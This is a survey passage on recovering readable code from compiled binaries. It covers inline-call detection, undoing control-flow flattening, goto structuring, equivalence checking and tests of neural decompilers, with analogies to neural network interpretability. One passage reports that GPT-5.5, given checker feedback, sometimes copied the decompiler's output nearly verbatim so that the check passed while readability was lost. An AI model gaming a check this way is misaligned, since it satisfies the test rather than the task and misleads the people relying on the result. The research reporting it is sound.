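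The detector handles several inlined calls in a row poorly, as Abusabha and colleagues also note. If a training window contains several markers, they keep only the first, so the model never learns to detect the rest. The merging step then counts one call for every 20 windows in a run, rounded up, so it can easily count two neighbouring copies of the same function as one. This matters because programmers often write such calls together, as in the `strcpy` example.

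FUNCRE lists the inlined library functions for each decompiled function. It doesn't identify the lines that belong to each call or the arguments, so a decompiler can't use the list to restore the calls. The model also did poorly on most library functions with fewer than about 50 training examples, though having many examples didn't guarantee success.

Signatures, BINO and FUNCRE all depend on someone having compiled the function beforehand, so none of them would recover a helper like `clamp` that exists only in the program under study. A trained network has no source library to fingerprint, so researchers would have to start from patterns that people have already worked out, such as induction heads.

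### Searching for one function inside many others

Security analysts often want to find every binary function that contains a copy of a particular function, such as one with a known flaw. Most tools for comparing binary functions assume that two functions match as a whole or not at all. Jia and colleagues tested CodeCMR, a neural network that matches binary functions to source. It ranked the right source function first almost 80% of the time when the inlined code was shorter than the function's own code, but that rate fell to zero when the inlined code was longer.

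One remedy is to imitate the compiler. To match two functions, the tool Bingo guesses which calls a compiler would inline, expands them in both and compares the results. When Jia and colleagues used it to match unoptimised code with `-O3` code, its expansions covered 61% of the functions the compiler had inlined, but about 69% of the expansions were unnecessary. They suggest expanding calls only in the less optimised function, because a higher optimisation level mostly adds to the inlining done at a lower one. Their method would expand one call at a time and keep an expansion if it makes the two functions more similar.

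Jia, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection*, try to recognise the partial match directly. Their motivating example is `do_free_upto`, an OpenSSL function whose missing check lets an attacker crash a program. At `-O3`, GCC copied it into five other functions, which all inherited the flaw. For the two that Jia, Fan and colleagues examined, existing tools gave similarity scores below 50%.

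Their tool, CI-Detector, represents each function by its control-flow graph, with a count of the operations in each block. It ignores registers and addresses because these change with the surrounding code. A neural network turns each graph into a vector, and the similarity of two functions is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between their vectors. CI-Detector uses three such networks. The first is for functions that the compiler copied whole into a caller. The second is for functions that had others copied into them, which splits their original code into pieces. The third is for functions to which both happened. CI-Detector takes the highest of the three similarities and reports a match if it is above 0.55.

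The data came from 51 GNU projects, each compiled with and without inlining. Precision was 81% and recall about 97% on pairs from projects outside the training set. SAFE, an older similarity model, did little better than chance when the compiler had copied the entire function.

These scores come from a test in which half of all pairs were true matches, a far higher share than in a real search. They imply that CI-Detector also accepts about 23% of pairs that don't match. If one function in 1,000 contained the flaw, an analyst would sort through roughly 230 false alarms to find it. The test was also easier than most searches because both functions in a pair were compiled with the same compiler and optimisation level for the same processor.

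Many of the misses happen because the inlined function is much smaller than the function that contains it. In the text-processing program gawk, CI-Detector missed a six-block function inside an 857-block one. False alarms often involve small functions that do something common. For example, `free_token` releases memory, as do many functions that don't contain it.

### Outlining

Compilers can also do the reverse, which is called outlining. They find a sequence of instructions that recurs in a program, move it into a new function and replace each occurrence with a call, which makes the program smaller. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #106* gives an example from an iOS debugging program, in which one fragment contains only two instructions besides the return but saves space because many places use it.

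An outlined fragment looks like a function, with an entry, a return and often many callers, but no programmer wrote it as one. Suppose several functions share a fragment that multiplies one register by four and adds another. The fragment has no parameters in the usual sense. It reads whatever its caller left in those two registers and puts the result in a third. A decompiler that treats the fragment as an ordinary function loses track of the data flowing into and out of it, and Hex-Rays then displays the affected registers as possibly undefined.

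The solution is to inline the fragment again. Once an analyst marks it as outlined, the decompiler copies its body back into each caller, and the undefined values disappear. A short script can mark thousands of fragments at once if the binary still has its function names and the compiler named the fragments by a pattern. Otherwise, the analyst has to recognise them by what they do.

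## Undoing control-flow flattening: tests on obfuscated programs

Control-flow flattening makes programs slower, unlike instruction scheduling and inlining, and people use it to make programs hard to understand. Wang, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *Software Tamper Resistance*, proposed it for software that has to run on a computer the software's owner can't trust, such as an online game that a player might alter to cheat. By their estimate, converting half of a program's branches makes it take about four times as long to run and nearly doubles its size. Vanderbeken (2013), in *Mise à plat de graphes de flot de contrôle et exécution symbolique*, presents a method for undoing flattening, with results from a study of the code that Apple's iOS used for digital signatures. Malware authors also flatten their programs, and *Don't Flatten Yourself* (2023) is a guide for analysts who have to read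 such malware quickly, for example while responding to an attack.

### From an `if` to a loop

With `square` inlined, the function `score` has one `if` and one `return`:

```c
int score(int a, int b, int bonus) {
    int base = a * a;
    if (bonus)
        base = base + b * b;
    return base;
}
```

László and Kiss (2009), in *Obfuscating C++ Programs via Control Flow Flattening*, give a rule for flattening each kind of C++ statement. Their algorithm splits the function into blocks, numbers them and puts them side by side in a `switch` statement inside a loop. Each block ends by setting a state variable to the number of the block that should run next. For an `if`, the algorithm creates a block that does nothing except test the condition and choose between two numbers. If there is no `else`, the second number belongs to whatever follows the `if`. For `score`, this gives:

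```c
int score(int a, int b, int bonus) {
    int base;
    int state = 1;
    while (state != 0) {
        switch (state) {
        case 1: base = a * a;                          state = 2; break;
        case 2: if (bonus) state = 3; else state = 4;  break;
        case 3: base = base + b * b;                   state = 4; break;
        case 4: return base;
        }
    }
}
```

The `switch` acts as a dispatcher, which sends execution to the block that `state` names. The transitions are:

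| State | What the block does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | squares `a` | 2 |
| 2 | tests `bonus` | 3 if nonzero, 4 if zero |
| 3 | adds the square of `b` | 4 |
| 4 | returns `base` | none |

If `bonus` is nonzero, the blocks run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Otherwise they run in the order 1, 2, 4. A real obfuscator can also shuffle the blocks and use arbitrary state numbers, so the order of the cases doesn't indicate the order in which the blocks run.

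László and Kiss flattened 23 functions from three sets of benchmark programs. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function's control-flow graph, rose by a factor of 3.95 on average and 5 at most.

### Why the graph no longer shows the order

In the flattened graph, the dispatcher has an edge to every block, and every block except the last has an edge back to the dispatcher. Wang and colleagues write that every block could therefore be the immediate predecessor of every other. The graph allows block 3 to run first and add to a `base` that has no value yet. The order of execution now depends on the values of `state`, which the graph doesn't show. A structuring algorithm would print the loop and the `switch`, which is correct but hardly helps the reader.

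Constant propagation, which follows known values through a program, is not enough to recover the order of the blocks from `state`. It merges the possible values wherever paths meet, and in a flattened function nearly all paths meet at the dispatcher. There, `state` could be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the analysis treats it as unknown. The result could be more precise given the block that had just run, but the graph no longer shows which one that was. Control-flow analysis and data-flow analysis now each need the other's results.

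An ordinary transformer has no dispatcher, since its layers run in the same order on every input. Looped transformers, which reuse one block of layers many times, come closer to having one. Flattening is therefore a weaker analogy for most networks than scheduling or inlining. The methods for undoing it still raise the question, for any network, of how much researchers can learn from the stored program and how much they can learn only by running it.

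### Recovering the transitions

The standard recovery has five steps:

1. *Find the dispatcher.* It sits at the head of a loop and has far more incoming and outgoing edges than an ordinary block. Udupa, Debray and Madou (2005), in *Deobfuscation*, point out that this distinctive shape makes flattening easy to recognise.
2. *Identify the state variable.* The dispatcher tests it, and blocks set it before they jump back.
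3. *Compute each block's next state.* Blocks 1 and 3 assign a constant, so constant propagation within the block is enough. Block 2 has two possible next states, and the tool must also record the condition that selects between them. When a block computes its next state in a roundabout way, a tool can use symbolic execution, which runs the code with symbols in place of unknown inputs. For block 2 the result is a formula, "3 if `bonus` is nonzero, otherwise 4".
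4. *Reconnect the blocks.* The tool replaces each jump to the dispatcher with a direct jump to the next block. Block 2 gets a conditional jump to block 3 or block 4.
5. *Delete the dispatcher.* Nothing reads `state` any more, so the tool can remove its assignments as well.

Merging blocks 1 and 2 then gives back the triangle that `score` had before flattening.

Wang and colleagues foresaw this attack. An attacker who captures the initial state can simulate the first block, learn which block comes next, and repeat. Each block needs only one simulation, so the time grows in proportion to the number of blocks. As a defence, they suggested unrolling loops and adding equivalent blocks for the program to choose among at random as it runs.

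Compiled code adds further problems, and *Automated Deobfuscation of Android Native Binary Code* (2019) describes three that its tool, DiANa, has to handle. The compiler and the obfuscator often split the original blocks and reuse the pieces, so the tool must first work out which blocks carry out the program's original computation. Most blocks now end in an unconditional jump, which no longer shows whether a block originally had two successors. The next state can also depend on the path execution took to reach a block, so DiANa has to carry information from block to block without following an unmanageable number of paths.

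### Static recovery on ten programs

Udupa and colleagues tested two static methods, meaning methods that examine a program without running it. One makes a separate copy of the dispatcher for each block that jumps to it. Information from different blocks then no longer mixes, and ordinary constant propagation can find the successors. The other method tests whether a path is possible by writing its instructions and branches as a logical formula. For the path from block 1 through the dispatcher to block 3, the formula is

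$$\exists\, a, b, \mathit{bonus}\;\big[\mathit{state} = 2 \;\wedge\; \mathit{state} = 3\big].$$

The first condition comes from the assignment in block 1 and the second from the dispatcher's choice of block 3. No values satisfy both, so the tool can rule out the path. The path from block 2 to block 3 stays because a nonzero `bonus` makes it possible. The solver is the Omega calculator, which Snavely and colleagues also used to undo speculation.

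The tests used ten SPECint-2000 programs, compiled with GCC at `-O3`. Flattening about 88% of their functions multiplied the number of control-flow edges by 55 to 60 on average. Udupa and colleagues compared each recovered control-flow graph with the graph from before obfuscation. They measured extra edges and missing edges, each as a share of all edges in the obfuscated program.

On basic flattening, the path test recovered all ten original graphs without error, taking between 7 seconds and 21 minutes per program. The copying method left an average of 0.7% surplus edges, many of which a routine clean-up would have removed. The method took several hours because the copies add many edges.

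Udupa and colleagues also tried two hardened versions, both based on Wang's work. In the first, the caller writes the state numbers into a global array at a random position, and the flattened function reads them from there, so the constants are no longer in the function. The second version also adds two artificial blocks for every original one. One runs and sets the correct state numbers through pointers. The other appears to set different numbers but never runs, which is hard to determine by static analysis. The static path test removed no edges from either version because it analyzed one function at a time and couldn't track pointers.

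*On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017), a survey, describes dispatchers as resistant to static analysis but vulnerable to methods that run the program. Udupa and colleagues' results support this only for the hardened versions. Wang and colleagues proved that finding the exact targets of a dispatcher's jumps is NP-hard in programs that use general pointers. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a program. Each path through the program assigns true or false to a set of variables, and the final jump can reach one particular address only if some path satisfies every clause. The result covers only exact answers in the worst case, so it leaves open whether an analyst can recover most of the edges in a typical program. It also doesn't apply to someone who can run the program and watch.

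### Recovery from execution traces

A trace records the instructions that a program executed on a particular input, along with the values they used. It shows the value of `state` at every pass through the dispatcher, however the program computed it. Abusabha and Hwang describe an early decompiler by Cifuentes and colleagues that similarly ran binaries to find jump destinations that the program computed.

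But a trace contains only the paths that ran. If every recorded call to `score` has a nonzero `bonus`, the transition from block 2 to block 4 never appears, and the recovered function returns `a * a + b * b`. Static analysis tends to make the opposite error, keeping transitions that can never happen.

Udupa and colleagues combined the two. Their tool starts with the edges in the trace and propagates constants only along them, so blocks that never ran can't contribute false state numbers. If a branch went only one way in the trace and the constants don't force that direction, the tool adds the other direction too. In `score`, this rule would restore the missing branch, since `bonus` is not a constant.

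| Version of flattening | Edges removed, static analysis alone | Edges removed, with traces | Edges wrongly removed, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| State numbers passed in by the caller | none | about 73% | none |
| Artificial blocks and pointers | none | about 78% | 0.06% |

For the first version, the surplus edges that remained ranged from 4.5% in `mcf` to 43.7% in `vpr`. Poor coverage explains at least part of this, because the researchers counted every added edge in a function that never ran as a failure. Better test inputs would probably have raised the scores. In other respects the test favoured the tool, because the researchers implemented both the obfuscation and its removal, and left out library functions and functions that already contained a `switch`. They also expected that combining several kinds of obfuscation would affect the results.

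Interpretability researchers face the same limit on coverage when they train probes and SAEs on activations recorded from a chosen set of inputs. If none of those inputs trigger a particular transition, the recorded data won't include it.

### Simplifying a trace too far

In *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code*, Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2015) rely on traces throughout and don't assume any particular obfuscation. Their main test used commercial tools that translate a program into instructions for an invented processor and add an interpreter to run them. Although they did not test flattening, the interpreter's loop uses data to select each operation, much as a dispatcher selects a block.

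The method marks every value in the trace that depends on the program's input and works backwards from the output to find the instructions that affect it. It then replaces computed constants with their values, turns indirect jumps into direct ones, and deletes instructions whose results are never used. Finally, it builds a control-flow graph from the remaining instructions.

Simplifying a trace too far can hide how the program works. In one of the paper's examples, a program reads a number and computes its factorial with a loop. For the input 3, every multiplication in the trace involves known values, so constant propagation reduces the whole calculation to "write 6". That is the correct output for this run, but it doesn't show how the program gets from input to output. To avoid this, the method restricts how far it carries constants past branches that depend on the input. An explanation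 of a network based on a few prompts could similarly match the outputs for those prompts without being faithful to the computation.

The main test covered nine samples taken from malware and two small programs written for the purpose, protected with four commercial tools. The measure of success was

$$\mathrm{sim}(G_1, G_2) = 1 - \frac{\delta(G_1, G_2)}{|G_1| + |G_2|},$$

where $\delta$ is the number of blocks and edges that must be added or deleted to turn one graph into the other, and $|G|$ is the number of blocks and edges in a graph. Average similarity to the original was between 8% and 23% before deobfuscation, depending on the tool, and between 81% and 87% afterwards. The lowest individual result was 46%, for a data-compression program protected with VMProtect. Two samples protected with Themida have no result because the tracing software crashed on them.

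Incomplete coverage caused errors here too. In one sample, a branch went only one way during the recorded run, and the recovered graph reused an existing block where the original has a separate one. The system can reach paths that a trace misses by solving the recorded branch conditions for new inputs and running the program again. The similarity score doesn't measure behaviour, so a graph that scores 90% could still have a wrong edge at an important decision.

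### Tests of language models

Symbolic methods can become very slow on heavily obfuscated code. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which one problem took about 7.5 seconds before obfuscation and 438 seconds after flattening and translation for an invented processor. This slowdown is one reason researchers have tried language models instead.

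In *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025), the model Grok 2 received the assembly code of a flattened function whose state variable started at `0x64fd8a96`. The original function applies a different formula for each of the four possible values of its input's last two bits. Grok 2 matched three of the four values with the wrong formula. For example, it correctly recovered the formula for the value 3 but assigned it to the value 0. The model could work out what a block computed but misidentified when the block runs, which is the information that flattening hides.

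Mohseni and colleagues gave five models a prompt that led them through much the same steps as the standard recovery: find the dispatcher and the state variable, build the graph of transitions, put the blocks in order and delete what is left over. The test programs were C benchmarks obfuscated with O-LLVM and Tigress. Tigress flattens functions with Chenxi Wang's algorithm, according to its documentation page *Flatten*. GPT5 did best. Compared with a plain request, the step-by-step prompt improved its reconstruction of control-flow graphs by about 16% on average and its preservation of the program's behaviour by about 20.5%. These averages include programs with opaque predicates, conditions that look uncertain but always have the same outcome. The models read C source or compiler IR, which is easier than starting from a binary.

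*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests models on Hex-Rays-style code decompiled from binaries. Its benchmark uses 2,092 programs and every combination of six obfuscations, one of them flattening. With all six applied, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 63% for preserving meaning. A much smaller model trained specifically for deobfuscation scored 58%, and another small model with general training in binary analysis scored 55%.

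These scores are hard to interpret. Decompiled code usually won't run, so the researchers could not test whether the output behaves like the original. They instead combined a neural network's estimate of similarity with the overlap in features such as function calls and return values. Obfuscated code with added fake branches scored 71% before any model had processed it, although it does exactly what the original does. DeepSeek-R1's version scored slightly lower, at 69%, while a standard estimate of the effort needed to read the code fell by almost two thirds. Much stronger models have appeared since these tests, but a higher score would still not show that they had recovered the right transitions. Running the recovered code beside the original would be more informative. For the function that Grok 2 misread, a few inputs covering all four values of the last two bits would probably have exposed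 the mistake.

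## Comparing decompiler output with the source

Researchers judge decompiled code by how easy it is to read, how closely it resembles the source, and whether it behaves like the original program. A trained network has no source, so they can check only whether an explanation of it is readable and predicts its outputs.

*A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) compares 235 decompiled functions with their source. It calls a difference a correctness issue if it changes what the code does. In one example, the source function fills in a data structure and returns nothing, but the decompiled version returns a value. A readability issue preserves the behaviour but expresses it in a way C programmers normally wouldn't, such as adding 24 to an address instead of naming a field. Resembling the source doesn't always help the reader. Programmers sometimes wrap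 code in a loop that runs exactly once, and the paper doesn't count it as a fault when a decompiler leaves the loop out.

Even the decompiled version of `score` meets only some of the standards, since it is readable and correct but lacks a separate `square`. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure any of these qualities. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 53 different metrics in recent papers on decompiling with language models.

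### Where spurious gotos come from

The conflict is easiest to see in structuring, where algorithms such as Phoenix emit a `goto` when code matches no known pattern. According to Abusabha and Hwang, Phoenix's developers judged its output by counting gotos, with fewer being better. But programmers also write gotos, and Basque and colleagues found 3,754 in version 6.1 of the Linux kernel. They argue that a decompiler should keep these and remove only spurious gotos, which aren't in the source.

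Most spurious gotos come from optimisation. Here is a function much like one that Basque and colleagues use as an example:

```c
void steps(int a, int b) {
    if (a && b)
        puts("one");
    puts("two");
    if (b)
        puts("three");
}
```

If `a && b` is true, then `b` is true, so the second test is redundant on that path. An optimisation called jump threading skips it. To do so, the compiler has to copy the print that lies between the two tests:

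```c
void steps(int a, int b) {
    if (a && b) {
        puts("one");
        puts("two");
        goto third;
    }
    puts("two");
    if (b) {
third:
        puts("three");
    }
}
```

Basque and colleagues traced 3,002 gotos in Hex-Rays' output to their causes. The gotos came from 1,150 functions in Coreutils, which the researchers had compiled with GCC at `-O2`, with inlining turned off so that they could match functions to their source. GCC can save its intermediate code after every pass, so they searched these files for the pass that had introduced each goto. They then disabled that pass, recompiled and checked whether the goto disappeared. They found nine causes:

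| Effect on the code | GCC transformations |
|---|---|
| Duplicates statements | jump threading, clustering of blocks that often run together, loop header optimisations |
| Condenses repeated statements into one | common subexpression elimination, cross jumping, switch conversion |
| Other | inlining of built-in functions, switch lowering, calls to functions that never return |

About 17% of spurious gotos came from optimisations that GCC applies even at `-O0`.

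### Two ways to remove a goto

In *No More Gotos* (2015), Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues introduced DREAM, a decompiler that never produces gotos. They argue that structured code is easier for people to understand and for automated tools to analyse. Hex-Rays, another decompiler, produced 1,571 gotos in 49,514 lines for one sample of the Zeus malware, or about one every 32 lines.

DREAM doesn't match shapes. For each block $n$ in a region without loops, it works out the condition under which execution reaches the block:

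$$c(n) = \bigvee_{p \,\in\, \mathrm{preds}(n)} \big(c(p) \wedge \tau(p,n)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{preds}(n)$ is the set of blocks that lead directly to $n$, and $\tau(p,n)$ is the condition for going from $p$ to $n$. In the optimised version of `steps`, execution reaches the last print either directly from the first branch or through the test of `b`. The condition for reaching that print is therefore $(a \wedge b) \vee (\neg(a \wedge b) \wedge b)$, which simplifies to $b$. DREAM guards each block with its own condition, then combines blocks with opposite conditions into an `if` and an `else`. It first writes each loop as an endless loop with `break` statements, then rewrites it as a `while` or `do`-`while` loop where possible.

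These rules remove the goto from `steps` but keep both copies of `puts("two")`, one in the `if` and one in the `else`. The result is correct and easy to follow. On larger functions, the conditions can become long and repetitive, because simplifying a Boolean expression as far as possible is NP-hard. Even so, DREAM's output for Coreutils had fewer lines than Hex-Rays' for 72.7% of functions and fewer than Phoenix's for 98.8%.

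SAILR, Basque and colleagues' algorithm, tries to undo the optimisation that caused the goto. To reverse duplication, it searches near each goto for pairs of statements that read and write the same locations, then extends each match to neighbouring statements. Both copies must lead to the same next block, at least one of them through a goto. SAILR then merges the copies and adds any conditions needed to keep every path the same. In `steps`, it would merge the two copies of `puts("two")` and add a condition so that execution continues to the last print exactly when `b` is true, which reproduces the source.

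Compilers can also condense repeated code. If a function contains `return -1` in two places, cross jumping can keep one copy and replace the other with a jump. SAILR reverses this by copying the shared code back to where the jump started. It runs this step last because almost any goto could qualify. It also limits the copying so that a programmer's own jumps to shared clean-up code can remain.

When several optimisations have changed the same code, SAILR has to undo them in reverse order. In the Coreutils program `fmt`, jump threading duplicated a function call, and GCC then replaced a variable in one copy with its known value, 75. The copies no longer matched, like the two copies of `clamp`. SAILR first confirms that the variable can only be 75 on that path, then restores the variable and merges the calls.

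### Measuring distance from the source

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one graph into another, where each change adds or deletes a node or an edge. The source of `steps` and its optimised version both have six basic blocks and eight edges. Their graphs differ only in where execution goes after `puts("one")`. In the source, it goes to the block with the second print and the test of `b`, while in the optimised version it goes to the last print. Deleting one edge and adding another makes the graphs match, so the distance is 2. The extra copy of `puts("two")` doesn't change the distance because it is inside a block that both graphs have. Basque and colleagues also count function calls, which would reveal the extra copy.

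Computing the exact distance is NP-hard and, in their experience, usually too slow for graphs with more than 12 nodes, so they use an approximation called CFGED. It splits each graph into regions with one entry and one exit and adds up the distances between matching regions. CFGED gave the exact answer for 64% of 506 small functions, but it can be far off on large ones. In one case it reported a distance of 306 when the true distance was at most 4.

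Basque and colleagues compared six structuring methods on 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages. The distances are CFGED scores:

| | Gotos | Mean distance | Median distance | Function calls | Boolean operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 0 | 0 | 53,995 | 6,180 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.64 | 8 | 52,558 | 3,980 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 22.52 | 8 | 52,508 | 4,279 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 25.50 | 7 | 53,202 | 4,850 |
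| Phoenix | 8,497 | 22.64 | 8 | 51,167 | 2,685 |
| DREAM | 0 | 45.99 | 10 | 51,204 | 43,661 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 71.29 | 8 | 166,798 | 2,003 |

DREAM and rev.ng produce the fewest gotos, but their output is on average the furthest from the source. DREAM avoids gotos by repeating conditions, and its output has seven times as many Boolean operators as the source. The rev.ng algorithm copies code instead, and its output has three times as many calls as the source. A sparse circuit can similarly misrepresent a network by being simpler to read than the computation it describes.

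The medians are much closer together than the averages. Rev.ng has the same median as SAILR and Hex-Rays, so a minority of functions must account for its high average. These are probably large functions, for which CFGED is least accurate. Basque and colleagues also had to reimplement Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng's algorithm, because the original tools were unavailable, would not build or kept crashing.

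SAILR produced 56% fewer gotos than Hex-Rays and 69% fewer than Phoenix, with almost the same mean distance from the source. It therefore removes gotos without distorting the rest of the structure, but by this measure its output is no closer to the source overall. Basque and colleagues attribute part of the remaining distance to the approximation. They suggest the rest comes from choices the binary doesn't determine, such as whether a block belongs inside a loop.

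Although SAILR is based on a study of GCC, it also works on code from Clang, which uses similar optimisations. On 433 Coreutils functions compiled with Clang, SAILR produced 167 gotos and Hex-Rays produced 454. SAILR had almost no advantage on 45 functions compiled with Microsoft's compiler, where it produced 12 gotos and Hex-Rays produced 14.

A smaller distance may not mean that readers understand the code better. To support the link, Basque and colleagues use data from an earlier study in which people wrote C by hand to reproduce a given binary. For 30 participants working on one puzzle, the average distance fell as their compiled code got closer to the target. The distance thus tracks progress towards the source, but nobody tested how well readers understood the intermediate versions.

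### Proving that two versions behave alike

Goto counts and edit distances don't measure behaviour. Translation validation compares behaviour by checking each translation against its input, without proving that the translator is always right. *CF-GKAT* (2024) applies this idea to structuring by testing whether the input control-flow graph and the output code perform the same actions in the same order under the same circumstances.

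Checks like this matter more for neural decompilers, machine-learning models that generate source code from assembly or from a conventional decompiler's output. They can predict names and types that the binary doesn't contain, but their code is not guaranteed to be correct. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a function that splits a number $n$ into two factors, $x$ and $y$. It counts $x$ up from 1, setting $y$ to $n/x$ rounded down each time, and stops when $x \ge y$ and $xy = n$. The model LLM4Decompile generated a short, readable version that omits the test $xy = n$, so for 10 it gives 3 and 3 instead of 5 and 2. Ghidra's version is correct, though it contains a goto and names like `iVar1`.

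Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026), in *Faultless*, describe a tool that can catch such errors without the source. The tool, Faultless, compares the model's code with the output of a conventional decompiler, which is harder to read but more reliable. It runs both functions symbolically and uses a constraint solver to test whether they:

- return the same values;
- leave the same values in any memory the caller can reach;
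- make equivalent calls under equivalent conditions.

Function and variable names can differ as long as they correspond one to one.

Faultless must use induction to compare loops. It assumes that the two versions' variables match at the start of an iteration and tries to prove that they match at the end, so every loop in one version needs a counterpart in the other. The proof can fail even if the model correctly restored a loop that the compiler had restructured.

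No method can decide equivalence for every pair of functions, so Faultless rejects code whenever it can't find a proof. Dramko and colleagues tested it on pairs of source and decompiled functions that should nearly all be equivalent. Faultless proved equivalence for 51% of the unoptimised pairs and 43% to 45% of the optimised ones, and crashed on about a fifth. Wrongly accepting code is a more serious error, and Faultless sometimes does this too. In a separate test, it accepted 531 functions written by a neural decompiler, and unit tests showed that at least five were wrong. Most of the five involved a known gap in how Faultless handles memory that a loop changes.

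Dramko and colleagues then used Faultless to check GPT-5.5's rewrites of decompiled code. For programs compiled at `-O2`, it proved 78% of the rewrites equivalent to the decompiler's output. This rose to 92% when the researchers gave the model Faultless's feedback, up to three times. Some corrections fixed real errors, such as a function call that the model had dropped. But the model often went back to the decompiler's wording, for example by replacing `root->left` with arithmetic on an address, and in extreme cases it copied nearly the whole function. A copy passes the test but loses the readability that was the reason for using a model. The share of rewrites that Faultless could prove equivalent to the source stayed at 48%.

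The decompiler's layout also affects models that aren't trying to satisfy a checker. In *Echo* (2026), GPT-5.6's code was further from the source in graph edit distance when the model received Ghidra's output. Ghidra mostly recovers the control flow of the optimised binary, which can differ a lot from what the programmer wrote.

### How often fluent code is wrong

Benchmarks for neural decompilers usually recompile the output and run it on a fixed set of inputs. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, generated further inputs by fuzzing, which varies inputs automatically to reach more of a program's code. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on the new inputs. For one model, Nova, the figure reached 13% on one benchmark.

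The function `decode6` shows how tests can miss such errors. It converts an index into coordinates on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. The model SK2Decompile used one variable for both the normal width and the width of the last band. For an index of 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the last band is four columns wide and starts at column 12. The model's code multiplies the number of earlier bands, two, by 4 instead of 6, so it starts the last band at column 8 and returns (8, −2) instead of (12, 6). The code passed all ten supplied tests because none of them reached the last band. It matched the original on 70 of 100 generated inputs, while Ghidra's and Hex-Rays' versions matched on all 100.

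Liu and colleagues also tested 291 functions from real software libraries:

| System | Output compiles | Output matches the original on every input tried |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| Ghidra, rewritten by LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% |
| Ghidra, edited by DeGPT with a Qwen model | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| Hex-Rays, rewritten by GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 from assembly alone | 41% | 28% |

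LLM4Decompile made more of Ghidra's output compile, but nearly a third of the code that compiled behaved differently from the original. With Ghidra alone, between 1% and 2% of the code that compiled behaved differently.

Liu and colleagues link these errors to how models handle missing information. When Ghidra can't determine a type, it prints a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which may stop the code from compiling but lets the reader see that the type is unknown. A model tends to replace the placeholder with a plausible type. Some model outputs also contained new names, meaning fields, types or called functions found in neither the source nor the model's input. Among the library functions that compiled, 53% of those with new names behaved differently from the source, compared with 20% of the rest. The gap remained among functions of similar length, though difficult functions might still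 produce both more new names and more errors. DeGPT, which edits Ghidra's output in place, introduced few new names and stayed closer to Ghidra's results.

Such errors can also hide security flaws. Liu and colleagues decompiled 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, each of which crashed on a particular input. In 25 cases, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed, which never happened with Ghidra.

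Correct behaviour and closeness to the source can improve together. Shypula and colleagues' decompiler, Decaf, generates 32 candidate versions of a function, recompiles them and uses a second model to choose the one whose machine code looks most equivalent to the original binary. On functions compiled at `-O2` with their names removed, this raised the share that passed the supplied tests from 59% to 84%. It also reduced the normalised edit distance between the chosen text and the source from 59% to 56%. An earlier neural decompiler, Idioms, passed on 26%. Ghidra passed on 34%, but on 80% after the researchers added the declarations its output needed to compile, so most of its failures came from missing declarations rather than from the logic it recovered. These pass rates all rely on fixed tests like the ones `decode6` passed. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence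 in Decompilation* (2026) points out that even correct results don't guarantee that a program has the same internal structure as the original.

Decompiler rankings also depend on the standard used. Kohli and colleagues compared current methods on 45,000 samples. Agent4Decompile, which feeds compiler errors and test results back to a general-purpose model, did best at producing code that compiles and behaves correctly. SK2Decompile and FidelityGPT were better mainly in readability and similarity to the source text. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the conflict was larger. Neural decompilers beat commercial tools on understandability there, but their functional correctness was 52.2% lower. That benchmark used a language model to judge code quality.

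### What readers understand

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, 30 of them students, answered questions about four decompiled functions. For each function, participants saw either Hex-Rays' plain output or the same code with variable names and types suggested by a model called DIRTY. They preferred DIRTY's names, but the suggestions made no statistically significant difference to how many questions they answered correctly or how long they took.

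Yang and colleagues also checked whether standard similarity metrics predicted comprehension. BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, did not correlate significantly with correct answers. Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure that BINO uses for instruction kinds, correlated negatively (−0.22), and BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model, correlated positively (0.23). By every metric except BERTScore, readers tended to answer more slowly when names were closer to the source. This is weak evidence that better names do harm, because the metrics were compared across only four functions, which also differed in difficulty. The study also did not vary control flow, so it doesn't show whether DREAM's output or SAILR's is better for readers.

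One function in the study visits every node of a tree and calls another function at each. Its arguments include the function to call and some extra data to pass along, and DIRTY swapped the names and types of these two. Almost everyone who saw the plain output matched the arguments to their purposes correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got them wrong. Many of them said the names made the answer obvious. Those who got it right had generally looked at the function's body, which calls only one of the two arguments.

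## Arguments for and against treating a network as a compiled program

Every experiment so far began with a program that somebody had written. Nobody writes the program in a trained network, so the case for using decompilers' methods there starts with an argument that the two are alike. The best-known version comes from Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), who pairs their parts like this:

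| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

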